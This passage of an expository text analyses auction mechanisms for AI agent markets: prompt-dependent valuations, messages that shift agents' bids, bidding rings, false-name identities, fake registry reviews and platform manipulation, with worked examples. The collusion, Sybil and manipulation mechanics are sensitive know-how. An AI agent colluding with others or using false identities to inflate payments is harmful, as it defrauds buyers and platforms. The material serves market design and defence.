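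If the flawed argument worked, it would also refute VCG for every other kind of participant, including those with perfectly stable preferences. The lie in the third step is to submit the numbers 0 and 12. An agent can do this without ever having seen a second prompt, and so can a person or a firm.

The theorem therefore doesn't refute the claim that truth-telling is a dominant strategy. Guo also argues informally that VCG assumes each participant has one true valuation, whereas the same model can have different valuations under different prompts. But if the prompt stays fixed from the report until the outcome, the model's valuation under that prompt is an ordinary type, and reporting it truthfully is optimal. Guo's proof itself assumes that the agent knows its valuation under the prompt it has received.

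If an agent's prompt changes between its report and the start of the work, an honest report can become wrong. No payment rule can prevent this, because the report matched the agent's preferences at the time. The agent then has no fixed type, and it isn't clear what a truthful report would be.

One reply is that the relevant type belongs to the operator, who keeps the profit and bears the cost, neither of which changes when someone rewrites the prompt. Guo's main example is a compliance assistant that serves a financial institution, its regulators and its auditors, each with a different prompt. On this view, the assistant represents three participants with different interests rather than one with contradictory preferences, and VCG can treat them separately.

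The reply also applies to a single operator who tries two prompts and gets two different valuations for the same task. At least one valuation misstates what the operator would gain. VCG gives the operator a reason to find out which, since a wrong report can only lower its profit.

This works best when the operator's gain is a definite sum of money, such as the cost of computing time. It works less well when the operator asks an agent to buy "a good logo at a fair price" and leaves the valuation to the agent. If two equally reasonable prompts produce bids of $200 and $300, the operator may have no number in mind that would show which is right. A posted price reduces this problem but does not remove it. At $100, the agent would buy under either prompt, and the difference between the bids would matter only at prices between $200 and $300.

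Guo's own estimates suggest that prompt changes are a smaller problem than the models' existing departures from the best strategy. On a set of strategic games, four models from GPT-4 to Mixtral-8x22B departed from the best strategy in 11% to 19% of cases, even when finding it required at most two steps of lookahead. Reversals caused by the prompt added 1.5 to 3.1 percentage points. These are older models playing general games, so the figures don't transfer directly to capability reports.

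Guo recommends replacing VCG with obviously strategy-proof mechanisms. The clock experiments support that recommendation even without the theorem, because they show that models can follow an honest strategy more easily one step at a time.

### Messages that shift a report

Wording is more dangerous when someone chooses it to change a rival's or supplier's report. Sun and colleagues analyse a second-price auction in which outside messages can shift each bid by up to δ in either direction without changing the facts of the transaction. They prove that this lowers welfare by at most 2δ.

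The same argument applies to the earlier task, which costs agent A 30 and agent B 45. If messages can move either agent's reported cost by up to 8, someone could persuade A to report 38 and B to report 37. B would then win, and the work would cost 15 more than necessary.

The loss could not have exceeded 16, or 2δ. The winner must have reported a cost no higher than A's report, which is at most 8 above A's true cost. The winner's true cost is at most 8 above its own report, so it exceeds A's true cost by at most 16. This bound applies to a single task, and the errors can add up over several tasks.

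Manipulation can also transfer money without changing who wins. If the buyer persuades both agents to report 8 less, A still gets the task but receives 37 instead of 45. The buyer can do this without knowing anyone's costs. If B's true cost were 35, the same messages would cut the payment to 27, and A's operator would lose 3 by winning. A platform that sees only the reports can't detect the manipulation, because agents with lower costs would honestly report the same numbers.

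None of this makes lying optimal, since the operator still does best if its agent reports the true cost.

Sun and colleagues assume a limit δ without measuring it. Shah and colleagues tested a change of description that gives a rough idea of its size. The change raised GPT-4o's average bid by 5.6% of the average value and lowered Gemini 2.0 Flash's by 4.3%. The descriptions were neutral and the effects are averages, so a counterparty that chose its words to influence a particular agent might have a larger effect.

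Sun and colleagues show that an operator can protect itself from the influence of messages if its agent commits in advance to a fixed rule for calculating its report. The rule may use only a standardized record of the facts and a value that the operator sets privately before the agent reads any messages. An operator could still commit to a dishonest rule, but would gain nothing by it in a second-price auction.

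A standardized record of a job is easier to write for routine work with a known cost than for custom work. To estimate the cost of moving a checkout to a new library, an agent has to read the buyer's description of the code. If the buyer writes that "any competent developer could do this in an hour", the sentence may be useful information, an attempt to lower the price, or both. Someone has to decide which parts of the description belong in the record.

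### Operators who misinform their own agents

An operator has every reason to give its agent the true value if the agent simply passes that value on. This changes when the agent learns how to bid from repeated auctions. In *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents* (2022), Yoav Kolumbus and Noam Nisan find that operators in a second-price auction can gain by misinforming their own agents, without any agreement or side payment between operators.

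An agent's regret is how much more it would have earned by making the best single bid every time. A regret-minimizing agent learns to keep its regret small on average. One common method gives every possible bid a weight, increases the weight of bids that would have earned more, and chooses each bid with probability proportional to its weight.

Suppose two such agents repeatedly bid for an item that is worth 0.4 to one operator and 0.5 to the other. Both operators tell their agents the true value. The agents begin by trying many bids. The agent with the higher value soon learns that bids above 0.4 do best, because they win even when the other agent bids its full value, and it settles on bids in that range.

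The 0.4 agent then stops learning which bids are better, because every bid up to 0.4 now loses and earns nothing. It keeps making low bids about as often as it did when its rival began to win every time. It has no regret, since no other bid would have made a profit. But its bid sets the price, so the average price stays below 0.4, the price that two honest bids would produce.

The low price gives the other operator a reason to lie. If it tells its agent that the item is worth 0.6, that agent learns to bid above 0.5 and wins. The agent with the true value of 0.5 then stops learning instead, and its bids set the price. The lie is profitable if those bids average less than 0.4.

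The next table illustrates this by assuming that the losing agent bids 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to the value it was told, each equally often. This assumption overstates the effect, because a real agent learns in early rounds to favour its higher bids. Profits are averages per auction.

| Value told to the 0.4 operator's agent | Value told to the 0.5 operator's agent | Average price | Profit of the 0.4 operator | Profit of the 0.5 operator |
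|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.35 | 0 | 0.15 |

In the second row, the item goes to the operator that values it less, which wastes 0.1 in every auction. In the third row, the 0.5 operator wins it back by exaggerating as well. Each operator's best instruction now depends on what the other has told its agent, so each has to guess how the other will lie, which the second-price rule was supposed to make unnecessary.

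A first-price auction works better with these agents. The winner pays its own bid, so the 0.5 agent learns to lower its bid when its rival bids low. Once it bids below 0.4, the rival's higher bids start to win, and the rival resumes learning. This pushes the winning bid back up close to 0.4. If the bidding settles, the 0.5 agent wins and pays about 0.4, as it would with honest bids in a second-price auction.

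The long-run price thus depends on what the losing operator told its agent. If the operator with a value of 0.4 claimed 0.6, its agent would win at about 0.5 and the operator would lose 0.1 each time. Kolumbus and Nisan conclude that telling one's own agent the truth is a dominant strategy in the first-price auction.

In a market where agents compete to perform tasks, the error is in the opposite direction. With second-price payments, a losing agent would keep asking for more than its cost, so the buyer would pay the winner more than the second-lowest cost. An operator could then profit by telling its own agent that the work costs less than it does, because the agent would learn to ask for less and win the work.

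This is consistent with the VCG proof, which covers a participant that chooses its report in a single auction. Here, the operator chooses only what to tell its agent, and the agent's learning method turns that into thousands of bids. The agents are also simple learning algorithms, whereas GPT-4o showed no learning over 15 rounds. The result therefore applies more directly to operators that train bidding software than to those that prompt a language model separately for each task.

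The choice of payment rule therefore depends partly on how the agents produce their bids. A model that bids the value stated in its prompt reports optimally under second-price payments, but in a first-price auction it would pay that full value whenever it won and earn nothing. For agents that learn over many auctions, first-price payments can work better than second-price ones. A platform open to both kinds of agent would have to find out which kind it was dealing with.

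## What a coalition can gain under VCG payments

The proof that honesty is optimal under VCG covers only changes to one participant's report at a time. Part of each participant's payment depends on what the others could have achieved without it. The participant can't change that part, but the others can through their own reports, often without losing anything themselves. Operators who agree on their reports beforehand can therefore raise one another's payments.

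In the earlier example, a task is worth 100 to an honest buyer, and agents A, B and C can do it at costs of 30, 45 and 60. With honest reports, A does the work and receives 45. If B reports 60 instead, A still wins but receives 60. B's operator gives up nothing, since B would have lost anyway, and the joint profit of A's and B's operators doubles from 15 to 30. If C's operator joins them, B and C can both report 100. The platform then has no worthwhile alternative to A and pays it 100, the most the buyer will pay.

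| Coalition | Payment to A | Joint profit if honest | Joint profit if colluding | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | – | – | 55 |
| A and B | 60 | 15 | 30 | 40 |
| A and C | 45 | 15 | 15 | 55 |
| B and C | 45 | 0 | 0 | 55 |
| A, B and C | 100 | 15 | 70 | 0 |

A coalition, which the auction literature calls a ring, gains here only if it includes the two cheapest agents. Graham and Marshall (1987), in *Collusive Bidder Behavior at Single-Object Second-Price and English Auctions*, make the same point about sales, where the ring needs the two bidders with the highest values. Adding an expensive agent can still increase the ring's gain. C could not win this task by reporting honestly, but once A and B collude, only C's report keeps the price at 60, so C's cooperation is worth another 40 to the ring.

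### Why the agreement holds

Suppose A's and B's operators agree that B will report 60, and A still reports its true cost of 30. If B's operator breaks the agreement and reports less than 30 to win the task, it loses 15, just as it would without the agreement.

A first-price auction gives B a better opportunity to undercut A. The winner is paid its own ask, so A has to ask for almost 60 to earn what it earns in the VCG ring. If A asks for 59, B can ask for 58, win the task and make 13, which is more than half of what the ring gains. A could prevent this by asking for less than 45, but then the ring would gain nothing. Marshall and Marx (2006), in *Bidder collusion*, show more generally that a ring that can't control its members' bids can eliminate all competition among its members in a second-price auction, but not in a first-price auction.

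B's operator could also accept a side payment and still report 45, since it would lose nothing in the auction by doing so. A's operator would notice, because A would receive only 45, so it can make the side payment depend on the price. A's operator might in turn refuse to pay once the task is done, but B can then report its true cost on the next task. Rings should therefore be easier to sustain where the same operators meet often. Karaca and Kamgarpour (2018), in *Exploiting Weak Supermodularity for Coalition-Proof Mechanisms*, raise this concern about electricity markets, where the same generators bid day after day.

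What the platform discloses also affects how easily agents can collude. Graham and Marshall point out that an auctioneer who announces every bid helps a ring punish cheating. Marshall and Marx write in *The Vulnerability of Auctions to Bidder Collusion* that second-price auctions are reputed to be highly susceptible to collusion, but that details such as how bidders register and what they learn during the auction can prevent some kinds of collusion or unintentionally make them easier.

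### Finding the cheapest member and dividing the gain

The operators in a ring have the same problem as the platform, because they want the cheapest member to do the work but each knows only its own cost. B's operator might also exaggerate what its cooperation is worth, for example by claiming that B's cost is 35 and that its silence therefore raised the price by 25.

Graham and Marshall solve this with a knockout, an auction held inside the ring before the main auction. An outsider, called the ring centre, acts as its banker. Adapted to agents that compete for a task, the knockout works as follows.

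1. The centre pays every member the same fixed amount.
2. Each member privately reports its cost to the centre.
3. The member with the lowest report enters the main auction with that report. The others stay out or submit reports too high to matter.
4. If this member wins, it compares the platform's payment with the second-lowest cost reported inside the ring. If the payment is higher, it gives the difference to the centre.

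In the ring of A and B, A receives 60 from the platform and passes 15 to the centre. It keeps 45, which is what it would have received without a ring, and A also receives the fixed amount. The ring defeats the platform's Vickrey rule by using the same rule among its members, so reporting honestly to the centre is optimal for the same reason as in an ordinary second-price auction.

The centre sets the fixed amount to break even on average. Suppose each of three agents has a cost equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and the buyer will pay up to 100. A ring of two contains the two cheapest agents a third of the time. When it does, it raises the price by 25 on average, so each member can receive about 4 per task, averaged over all tasks. A ring of all three raises the price by 50 on average, and each member can receive about 17. Graham and Marshall prove that if the auctioneer's reserve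 price (the lowest price at which it will sell) stays the same, a member's expected payoff always rises with the size of the ring, so members do best when the ring includes everyone.

The centre can lose money on any single task because it pays the fixed amounts even when the ring gains nothing. *Collusion in Unrepeated, First-Price Auctions with an Uncertain Number of Participants* reports that Mailath and Zemsky (1991), in *Collusion in second price auctions with heterogeneous bidders*, solved this problem with a scheme in which the centre breaks even every time. It also reports that the original knockout extends to markets with several rings and an unknown number of bidders.

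Easily created identities cause trouble for a ring as well as for a platform, because an operator that joins the ring under two names collects two shares of the gain. *The Cost of Sybils, Credible Commitments, and False-Name Proof Mechanisms* (2023) states that this is true of any ring that gives the item to its best member and divides all of the gain among its members.

Coalition members do worse if they can't pay each other. McAfee and McMillan (1992, *Bidding rings*) find that a bidding ring without side payments can do no better than have all its members submit the same bid, while a ring with side payments in effect holds its own auction for the item. If A, B and C all asked for 100 and the platform chose among them at random, the work would cost 45 on average instead of 30, and their joint profit would average 55 instead of 70.

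When there are several tasks, colluding operators can each gain without side payments. Suppose there is a second task that A can do for 45, B for 30 and C for 60. If A and B each report 60 on the task they would otherwise lose, each receives 60 instead of 45 on the task it wins. Both operators gain 15, and neither gives up a task it would have won.

Real rings resemble these models in several ways. Graham and Marshall interviewed bidders who belonged to rings and auctioneers who fought them. They learned that rings last over time, share their gains equally, invite serious competitors to join, and merge when two meet at the same sale. Some contain smaller rings, which keep weak members from taking as much as strong ones. Members also bid against each other for show. Other rings are strangers at an estate sale who discover they want the same item and agree not to compete for it.

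One retired auctioneer said that in 40 years he had never attended an auction without a ring. This is one person's recollection of auctions for goods, so it is weak evidence of how common rings would be among AI operators. But AI agents could easily fake competition too, because a report of 60 from B looks just like an honest report from an agent with higher costs.

### Losers can collude too

In the examples so far, the ring included the agent that would have won anyway. When a job can be divided, agents that would all have lost can also win by colluding.

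Suppose a job is worth 100 to the buyer. Agent D can do all of it for 60. Agents E and F can each do half for 35, but half a job is worth nothing. If all three report honestly, D wins because E and F together would cost 70. D receives that 70, so its operator earns 10.

Now suppose E and F both report a cost of zero, and the platform gives them the job. Without E, it would have to use D at a cost of 60, so E appears to save 60 and receives that amount. The same calculation gives F 60. The buyer pays 120 for work worth 100, and the pair earns 50 after costs.

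The platform counts the same saving twice. E and F together replace D, whose cost is 60, but each receives the full 60 because D would get the job if either were missing.

E's operator can't do this alone. Whenever the pair wins, E receives 60 minus F's report. If F honestly reports 35 while E reports zero, E receives 25 and loses 10, while F receives 60 and earns 25. Each lie therefore benefits the partner rather than the liar. If both operators keep the agreement, each earns 25, so they don't need side payments. But each risks a loss if the other reports honestly. A single operator that owned both E and F would not face that risk.

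*Designing Coalition-Proof Reverse Auctions over Continuous Goods* (Karaca, Sessa and colleagues, 2018) gives two similar examples from electricity markets. In one, a grid operator needs 800 megawatts. Two generators can each supply 400, at costs of $100 and $400, and a third can supply all 800 for $600. If all three bid their true costs, the two smaller generators win and receive $200 and $500. If those two instead bid zero, they receive $600 each for the same power, and their joint profit rises from $200 to $700.

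In the other example, the grid operator needs 100 megawatts each of two types of supply, or 100 megawatts of a third type that replaces both. One generator offers the third type at a cost of $500. The cheapest offers of the separate types cost $350 and $250, or $600 together, so when everyone is honest the $500 generator wins and receives $600. If the two losers bid zero, they win and receive $400 each. Their total of $800 is $200 more than their combined costs.

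Their gain is smaller because each colluder has a direct rival. Another generator offers each separate type for $400, so the grid operator could replace either colluder for that amount. Without these rivals, each colluder would have received $500. Competition for the parts of a job therefore limits what losers can gain by colluding, even if the rivals win nothing.

### The condition that protects against losers

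Whether losers can profit depends on how the cost of the work changes as agents become available. Let c(S) be the lowest total reported cost of getting the work done by the agents in a group S. Adding an agent can only lower this cost or leave it unchanged. The condition is that an agent never saves more in a large group than in a smaller one. In symbols, for any group S contained in a larger group R, and any agent i in S,

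c(S without i) − c(S) ≥ c(R without i) − c(R).

Mathematicians call such a cost function supermodular. The agents are substitutes, so each becomes less useful as others arrive. But E and F are complements, because adding E saves nothing when only D is available and saves 60 when F is also available at a reported cost of zero.

Karaca and colleagues prove that if the condition holds for all possible reports, bidders who would lose if they reported honestly can't profit by changing their reports together. They also prove that no bidder can gain by splitting itself into several identities.

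1. Take a group that loses when it is honest, and suppose its members change their reports and win.
2. Each member receives its reported cost plus the amount it saves the platform.
3. Under the condition, these individual savings add up to no more than the group saves as a whole, so the platform doesn't count any saving twice.
4. Without the group, the work would cost what it cost when the group was honest and lost. The group's total payment is therefore at most that cost, minus whatever the remaining agents report for their share of the work.
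5. The group can make a profit only if its true costs are below this payment. It would then have been part of the cheapest assignment to begin with, which contradicts the assumption that it lost.

With a single task, the condition always holds, so B and C could not gain by colluding against A. Karaca and colleagues show that it also holds when an operator needs a fixed quantity of one kind of good and each extra unit costs a supplier more than the one before. For several kinds of good, their result also requires the operator's needs to have a structure closely related to the polymatroids that made greedy assignment exact in the computing networks described earlier.

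In the half-job example, suppose D is also willing to do half the job for 30. If E and F report zero, the platform could replace either of them with D for 30, so each receives only 30 and the pair loses 10. But D may have to read the whole codebase before it starts, so that the first half costs 40 and the second only 20. E and F would then receive 40 each, and the pair would gain 10. Such set-up costs are common in AI agents' work, so the condition will often fail.

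The condition guarantees safety whatever the agents' costs are, but a market that violates it is vulnerable only at some costs. If D charged 33 for half the job, for example, E and F would receive 66 for work that costs 70, so they would lose money.

Karaca and Kamgarpour measure how far a market is from meeting the condition. Their supermodularity ratio, γ, compares the joint saving of a group with the sum of its members' individual savings, and takes the worst case over all groups. It equals 1 if the condition holds and falls toward 0 as the double counting gets worse. They prove that losing colluders can gain at most

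(1/γ − 1) × (the lowest cost with honest reports − the lowest cost if the colluders report zero).

For E and F, the joint saving is 60 and the individual savings add up to 120, so γ is one half. They can gain at most (2 − 1) × (60 − 0) = 60. They actually gain 50, because doing the work costs them 10 more than it would have cost D. This limit is useful to a platform that knows its market's structure but not the agents' costs, although the number of groups it must check to calculate γ grows very quickly with the number of agents.

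Karaca and colleagues call an auction "coalition-proof" if losing bidders can't profit by colluding and no bidder can profit from using multiple identities. This definition is much narrower than the name suggests. The single-task auction with A, B and C meets it, yet A and B can still double their profit by colluding, and all three together can take the buyer's entire gain. Karaca and colleagues acknowledge that no mechanism can stop all the bidders from inflating their prices at once.

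### Holding agents back from identical tasks

When a buyer has several identical tasks, a ring can raise the price by keeping some of its own agents out. Suppose there are two tasks, each worth 100, and every agent can do one. The ring's agents have costs of 20 and 35, and two independent agents have costs of 40 and 70. If every agent reports honestly, both ring agents win. Each receives 40, the lowest losing cost, and the ring makes a total profit of 25.

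If the ring withdraws its agent with a cost of 35, the agents with costs of 20 and 40 do the work and the price per task rises to 70. The ring wins only one task but makes a profit of 50. The agent with a cost of 40 makes a profit of 30, although it took no part in the collusion.

Hiding capacity was unprofitable when A alone could do two tasks, because the platform calculated A's payment by removing all of A's capacity at once. Here, the platform calculates each ring agent's payment by removing only that agent, so its partner stays in the market and holds down the price. The ring raises that price by taking the partner out of the market.

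*Collusion-Resistant Auction Design using Side Information* (Kudva, Dowling and Aswani, 2025) works out a ring's best strategy in the corresponding sale, with several identical items and bidders who each want one. If the ring's members see all the bids and can exchange side payments and items, each member's best bid is either its true value or zero. Members that the ring wants to win can bid honestly, because a winner's bid doesn't set its own price, while the rest should bid zero to avoid raising the price for the others. The ring only has to decide how many members should bid their true values.

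Kudva and colleagues prove that the ring never wins more items than it would by bidding honestly, and sometimes gives up items to get a lower price. Outsiders do at least as well as they would if the ring bid honestly. The seller's revenue and total welfare stay the same or fall. In a market for tasks, the ring instead raises the price by holding back agents, as in the example.

They also show that a seller can make up for the damage by adding as many honest bidders as there are colluders. If all bidders' values come from the same distribution, expected welfare is then at least as high as in an honest auction without the newcomers. In the worst case, all the colluders bid zero, and the newcomers take their places. Kudva and colleagues conclude that only large coalitions substantially damage VCG.

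Their simulations support this for a crowded market with 10 items and 110 bidders. When 90% of the bidders colluded, revenue fell to 49% of its level under honest bidding if values were evenly spread, and to 39% if a few bidders had very high values. By a rough calculation from their formula, a ring of half the bidders would lower revenue by only about 4% in the evenly spread case, because the remaining 55 bidders would include enough with high values to keep the price up.

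Whether a ring counts as large depends on how many close competitors remain outside it. With only A, B and C in the market, a ring of two raises the price by a third. A platform for specialized work may have only a few suitable agents for a task, even if it has registered many. Recruiting more agents helps only if they stay independent, and the rings that Graham and Marshall describe deliberately invited strong newcomers to join.

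### Higher payments and wasted work

The money a ring gains is mostly a transfer from the buyer, but some rings also cause the wrong agents to do the work. The next table separates these two harms. The buyer's payment is the total paid to all winners.

| Ring | Buyer's payment if honest | Buyer's payment with the ring | Ring's extra profit | Extra cost of the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 45 | 60 | 15 | 0 |
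| A, B and C | 45 | 100 | 55 | 0 |
| E and F, with half a job each | 70 | 120 | 50 | 10 |
| Two winning generators | $700 | $1,200 | $500 | $0 |
| Two losing generators | $600 | $800 | $200 | $100 |
| Ring that withholds one of two agents | 80 | 140 | 25 | 5 |

The ring of A, B and C takes the buyer's entire gain, yet the cheapest agent still does the work. A platform that checks only whether it assigned tasks efficiently would not detect the collusion. Karaca (2020), in *On the theory and applications of mechanism design and coalitional games*, warns that collusion under VCG can also reduce efficiency. In the table, this happens when losers displace a cheaper winner or when a ring withholds a cheap agent. It can also happen when a ring cannot identify its cheapest member.

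Even an efficient ring can cause waste once buyers respond to it. Graham and Marshall show that a seller's best reserve price rises with the size of the ring. Similarly, a buyer of tasks facing a larger ring would lower her maximum price and miss some worthwhile deals.

Suppose again that a task is worth 100 and that three agents have costs equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100. If the agents compete, the buyer does best by refusing to pay more than 50, and one task in eight goes undone because all three agents cost more than that. If all three collude and she keeps her limit at 100, she gains nothing. Her best limit against them is about 37, which leaves one task in four undone, although each of those tasks was worth more to her than it would have cost.

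## Operators with several agents and platforms that bid

An operator who registers several agents under different names can coordinate their reports without involving anyone else, whereas separate operators who collude have to find one another, agree on how to divide the gain and trust each other to keep to the plan.

The earlier job is worth 100 if all of it is done and nothing if only half is. Agent D can do all of it for 60. Suppose one operator now owns agents E and F and can do each half for 35.

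| Names used | Reported cost | Who does the job | Payment to the operator | Operator's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 70 (honest) | D | 0 | 0 |
| One | 0 | The operator | 60 | −10 |
| Two | 35 for each half (honest) | D | 0 | 0 |
| Two | 0 for each half | The operator | 120 | 50 |

Under one name, the operator can win only by accepting a payment of 60, which is D's cost, for work that costs it 70. Under two names, it is paid 60 twice. It also avoids the risk that separate colluders face, because it controls both reports.

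An operator can gain from bidding under two names even when it reports its costs truthfully. If each half cost the operator 25, it would win under one name and receive 60. Under two names, it would receive 35 for each half, or 70 in total. Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara (2002), in *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions*, give the equivalent example for a sale. A bidder values two goods at 7 each, and a rival offers 12 for the pair. The bidder pays 12 under one name, but only 5 for each good, or 10 in total, under two.

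### Why no efficient mechanism can prevent it

A mechanism is false-name-proof if every participant does best by reporting honestly under a single name, whatever the others report and however many names it could use. Yokoo and colleagues include individual rationality in this definition, since a participant can always stay out. They prove that no auction of several goods can be both false-name-proof and efficient for all possible values.

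Their argument also works for the half-job example, with D's cost fixed at 60. Suppose a mechanism always chooses the cheapest way to do the job, pays losers nothing, and gives operators no reason to lie or use extra names.

1. Let agents E and F belong to different operators, and let each do half the job for 10. They win. E would still win if its cost were 49, and the mechanism would then have to pay it at least 49. It must therefore pay E at least 49 when its cost is 10, or E's operator would claim 49. The same is true of F.
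2. Now let one operator do both halves for 10 each. It could collect at least 98 by registering as E and F. To remove its reason for doing so, the mechanism has to pay it at least 98 under one name.
3. Finally, let the operator's true cost be 35 for each half. D should get the job, but the operator can claim a cost of 10 for each half and receive at least 98 for work that costs 70. Honesty is no longer its best choice, which contradicts the starting assumption.

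The proof doesn't use the VCG formula, so a different payment rule can't avoid the problem. A designer has to give up some efficiency or restrict the kinds of reports participants can make.

### Where VCG is safe

Yokoo and colleagues give a condition under which VCG is false-name-proof. For tasks, this is the same supermodularity condition that stops losing operators from profiting by collusion. When it holds, merging several names into one never lowers their owner's pay.

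Registering several agents as one participant can even raise the operator's profit. In the earlier example with two identical tasks, a ring with agent costs of 20 and 35 faced independent agents with costs of 40 and 70, and doubled its profit to 50 by withdrawing one agent. If one operator owns both of the ring's agents and registers them together, the platform removes both at once when it calculates the payment. The operator then receives 110 and makes a profit of 55 by reporting honestly. *VCG Under False-name Attacks* (2019) also includes a case in which extra names hurt the bidder who uses them.

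The operator has an incentive to disclose that it owns both agents. Even with disclosure, the buyer pays 110 instead of the 80 it would have paid two honest, independent owners. Disclosure ensures that the cheapest agents do the work, but it doesn't remove the operator's market power from owning both agents.

With several kinds of good, VCG is also false-name-proof under gross substitutes, meaning that a bidder who wants a good still wants it when the prices of other goods rise. Diminishing returns in each bidder's own valuation aren't enough to guarantee this. *Combinatorial Auctions with Decreasing Marginal Utilities* proves that a bidder can't gain from extra names if the other bidders' combined valuation has diminishing returns, but gives an example where the combined valuation lacks them even though each bidder's valuation has them.

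Both the true values and the reports must meet the condition. Yokoo and colleagues point out that one participant's foolish report can make it profitable for another to bid under false names. A platform could refuse reports that break the condition, but an agent that has to read a whole codebase before starting could not then report its set-up cost honestly.

A mechanism that resists false names may still be vulnerable to collusion between separate bidders, and vice versa. In one of Yokoo and colleagues' examples, VCG is false-name-proof, yet two bidders who each understate their interest in one good raise their gains from 2 to 10. With a posted price and a random choice among willing participants, separate colluders gain nothing, but each extra name gives an operator another chance of being chosen. If ten agents would accept a fee of 50, and one operator enters its agent under ten names,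 its chance of getting the task rises from 10% to 53%.

In the half-job market, a platform can stop extra names from raising the price by accepting only offers for the whole job. But if E and F belong to separate operators and can do half the job for 20 each, the platform has to give D the work at 60 even though E and F could do it together for 40. According to *VCG Under False-name Attacks*, earlier research found that, under reasonable conditions, a false-name-proof auction of m items can guarantee at most 2/(m + 1) of the best possible welfare. That is two thirds for two items and one fifth for nine. These are worst-case figures for auctions that sell items, and a typical market may lose much less.

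### Copies and accounts in agent registries

AI agents make false names easier to use because an operator can copy an agent at little cost, and every copy can do real work. A platform that tests E and F will find both competent. Running on the same model isn't good evidence of common ownership either, since many unrelated operators use the same models. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026) add in *Tempting the Agent* that software can create, run and coordinate the identities automatically.

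The public Ethereum-based registries described earlier show how easy it has become to create identities. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) puts the number of registered agent identities at more than 550,000 by October 2026. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines every registration and review on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
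|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents held by the top 1% of wallets | 58.5% | 12.1% | 54.9% |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents left with no feedback once flagged reviews are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Ownership of agents was already concentrated on the first day. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (Liu, 2026) reports that 394 wallets held the first 10,000 agents, and that ten of those wallets held 51.4% of the agents.

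Wallet counts can make control of agents look more or less concentrated than it is. One account on Base received 6,975 identities but passed nearly all of them on to different addresses, so it was distributing agents. On BNB Smart Chain, ownership looks evenly spread, yet two template descriptions account for most of the agents that have a usable description. *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes wallets that each register dozens of agents from large sets of wallets that register one agent each, and a limit on agents per wallet would stop only the first kind.

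Xiong and colleagues looked for coordinated reviewers by tracing the account that first sent money to each reviewer's wallet and grouping reviewers with the same source. A shared source doesn't prove common control, because strangers may use the same funding service, and the method misses an operator who funds each wallet from a different source. The percentages in the table are therefore rough, but some cases are hard to explain without coordination. On Base, one operator funded 80 wallets through a single contract. Each wallet gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the 80 then made no further transactions.

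The registry forbids owners to review their own agents, but it checks only the address, so an owner can write the review from a new wallet. A review typically costs between $0.0027 and $0.055 to submit, and one top score is enough to lift the median rated agent above 90 out of 100. Among agents that also had other reviews, the flagged reviews raised the median score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain.

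These measurements cover registrations and reviews, not bids. They show that operators can get extra identities for almost nothing, but not how often they would use them to raise VCG payments.

### Fees, stakes and identity checks

A registration fee discourages false names only if it exceeds what an extra name can earn. In the half-job example, the second name brings in 50, so a fee of 51 would be enough if the operator could use the name only once. If the operator could use it for twenty such jobs, the fee would have to exceed 1,000. Honest newcomers would pay the same fee for their only name, and many would stay away.

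A stake is a refundable deposit, so it costs both honest and dishonest operators less than a nonrefundable fee of the same size. At 5% annual interest, locking up $1,000 costs about 14 cents a day. Stakes work well when influence is proportional to the amount deposited, because splitting a deposit among several names then gives no extra weight. Sun and colleagues give the example of Kleros, a dispute-resolution system that selects jurors by stake. But a VCG payment depends on how much each name appears to save, regardless of its deposit.

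Deposits are more useful when an operator breaks a promise made under one of its names. *False-name-proofness with Bid Withdrawal* (2012) studies participants who submit reports under several names and withdraw some of them after seeing the outcome. Suppose E can do half the job for 35, and its operator invents F to offer the other half for nothing. The platform chooses the pair and owes E 60. The operator then withdraws F, which leaves the buyer with a useless half, and earns 25 if the platform still pays E. A large enough deposit from F would make this unprofitable, but if both names complete their work, the platform has no reason to keep the deposit.

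A deposit can also stop an operator from cheating a client and starting again under a new name. In the model that Gatta and colleagues develop, an agent stays honest if the gain from cheating is less than the sum of the future business it would lose, the cost of starting again and any deposit it would forfeit. A long record helps because it takes time to rebuild, but a good record also attracts larger jobs, which make cheating more tempting. Larger deposits discourage cheating but make honest work more expensive, and may affect how much effort an agent puts into it.

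Identity checks address false names more directly. If the platform knows that E and F have the same owner, it can remove both when it calculates the payment. The owner then receives 60 for both halves and loses 10 by winning. But the check has to identify who keeps the profit, and a verified account may not reveal this. An owner can register the second agent through another company or pay an acquaintance to register it, though using an acquaintance brings back the problem of trust.

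A platform can also limit the damage from false identities without identifying them. In AgentValve, each participant sets a limit on how much it trusts another, and a payment has to travel along a chain of these limits. If honest participants' limits for a fraudster's identities total 20, they can't have more than 20 in payments at risk, even if the fraudster creates thousands more identities that trust one another. Zhang and colleagues tested this with up to 10,000 false identities, and the limit held. A common payment cost about $0.04 to $0.21 to authorize.

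This protects clients from paying for work that never arrives. It wouldn't stop the operator in the half-job example, who delivers the work under both names. The buyer has no reason to complain about the work, and a satisfied client's feedback frees the trust limit for the next payment.

### Platforms that change the reports

The platform can also use false reports, and it sees everyone else's reports first. In the earlier example of a single task worth 100, A, B and C report costs of 30, 45 and 60. An honest platform gives A the task and pays it 45. The next table shows three ways a platform could profit by breaking the rules.

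| Platform's interest | What it does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| It wants to pay less | Invents a report of 31 | A wins but receives 31 |
| It earns a 10% commission on the payment | Hides B's report | A receives 60, and the commission rises from 4.50 to 6 |
| It owns an agent with a cost of 40 | Hides A's report and enters its own agent | Its agent wins, receives 45 and earns 5 |

In the last case, the work costs 10 more than it should. With honest rules, A would have won and received 40, the cost of the platform's agent, and that agent would have earned nothing.

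No operator can detect these changes if it sees only its own report and result. A's operator can't tell an invented report of 31 from a real one. When the platform hides B's report, B loses, as it would have anyway. When it hides A's report, A's operator can only assume that someone else was cheaper.

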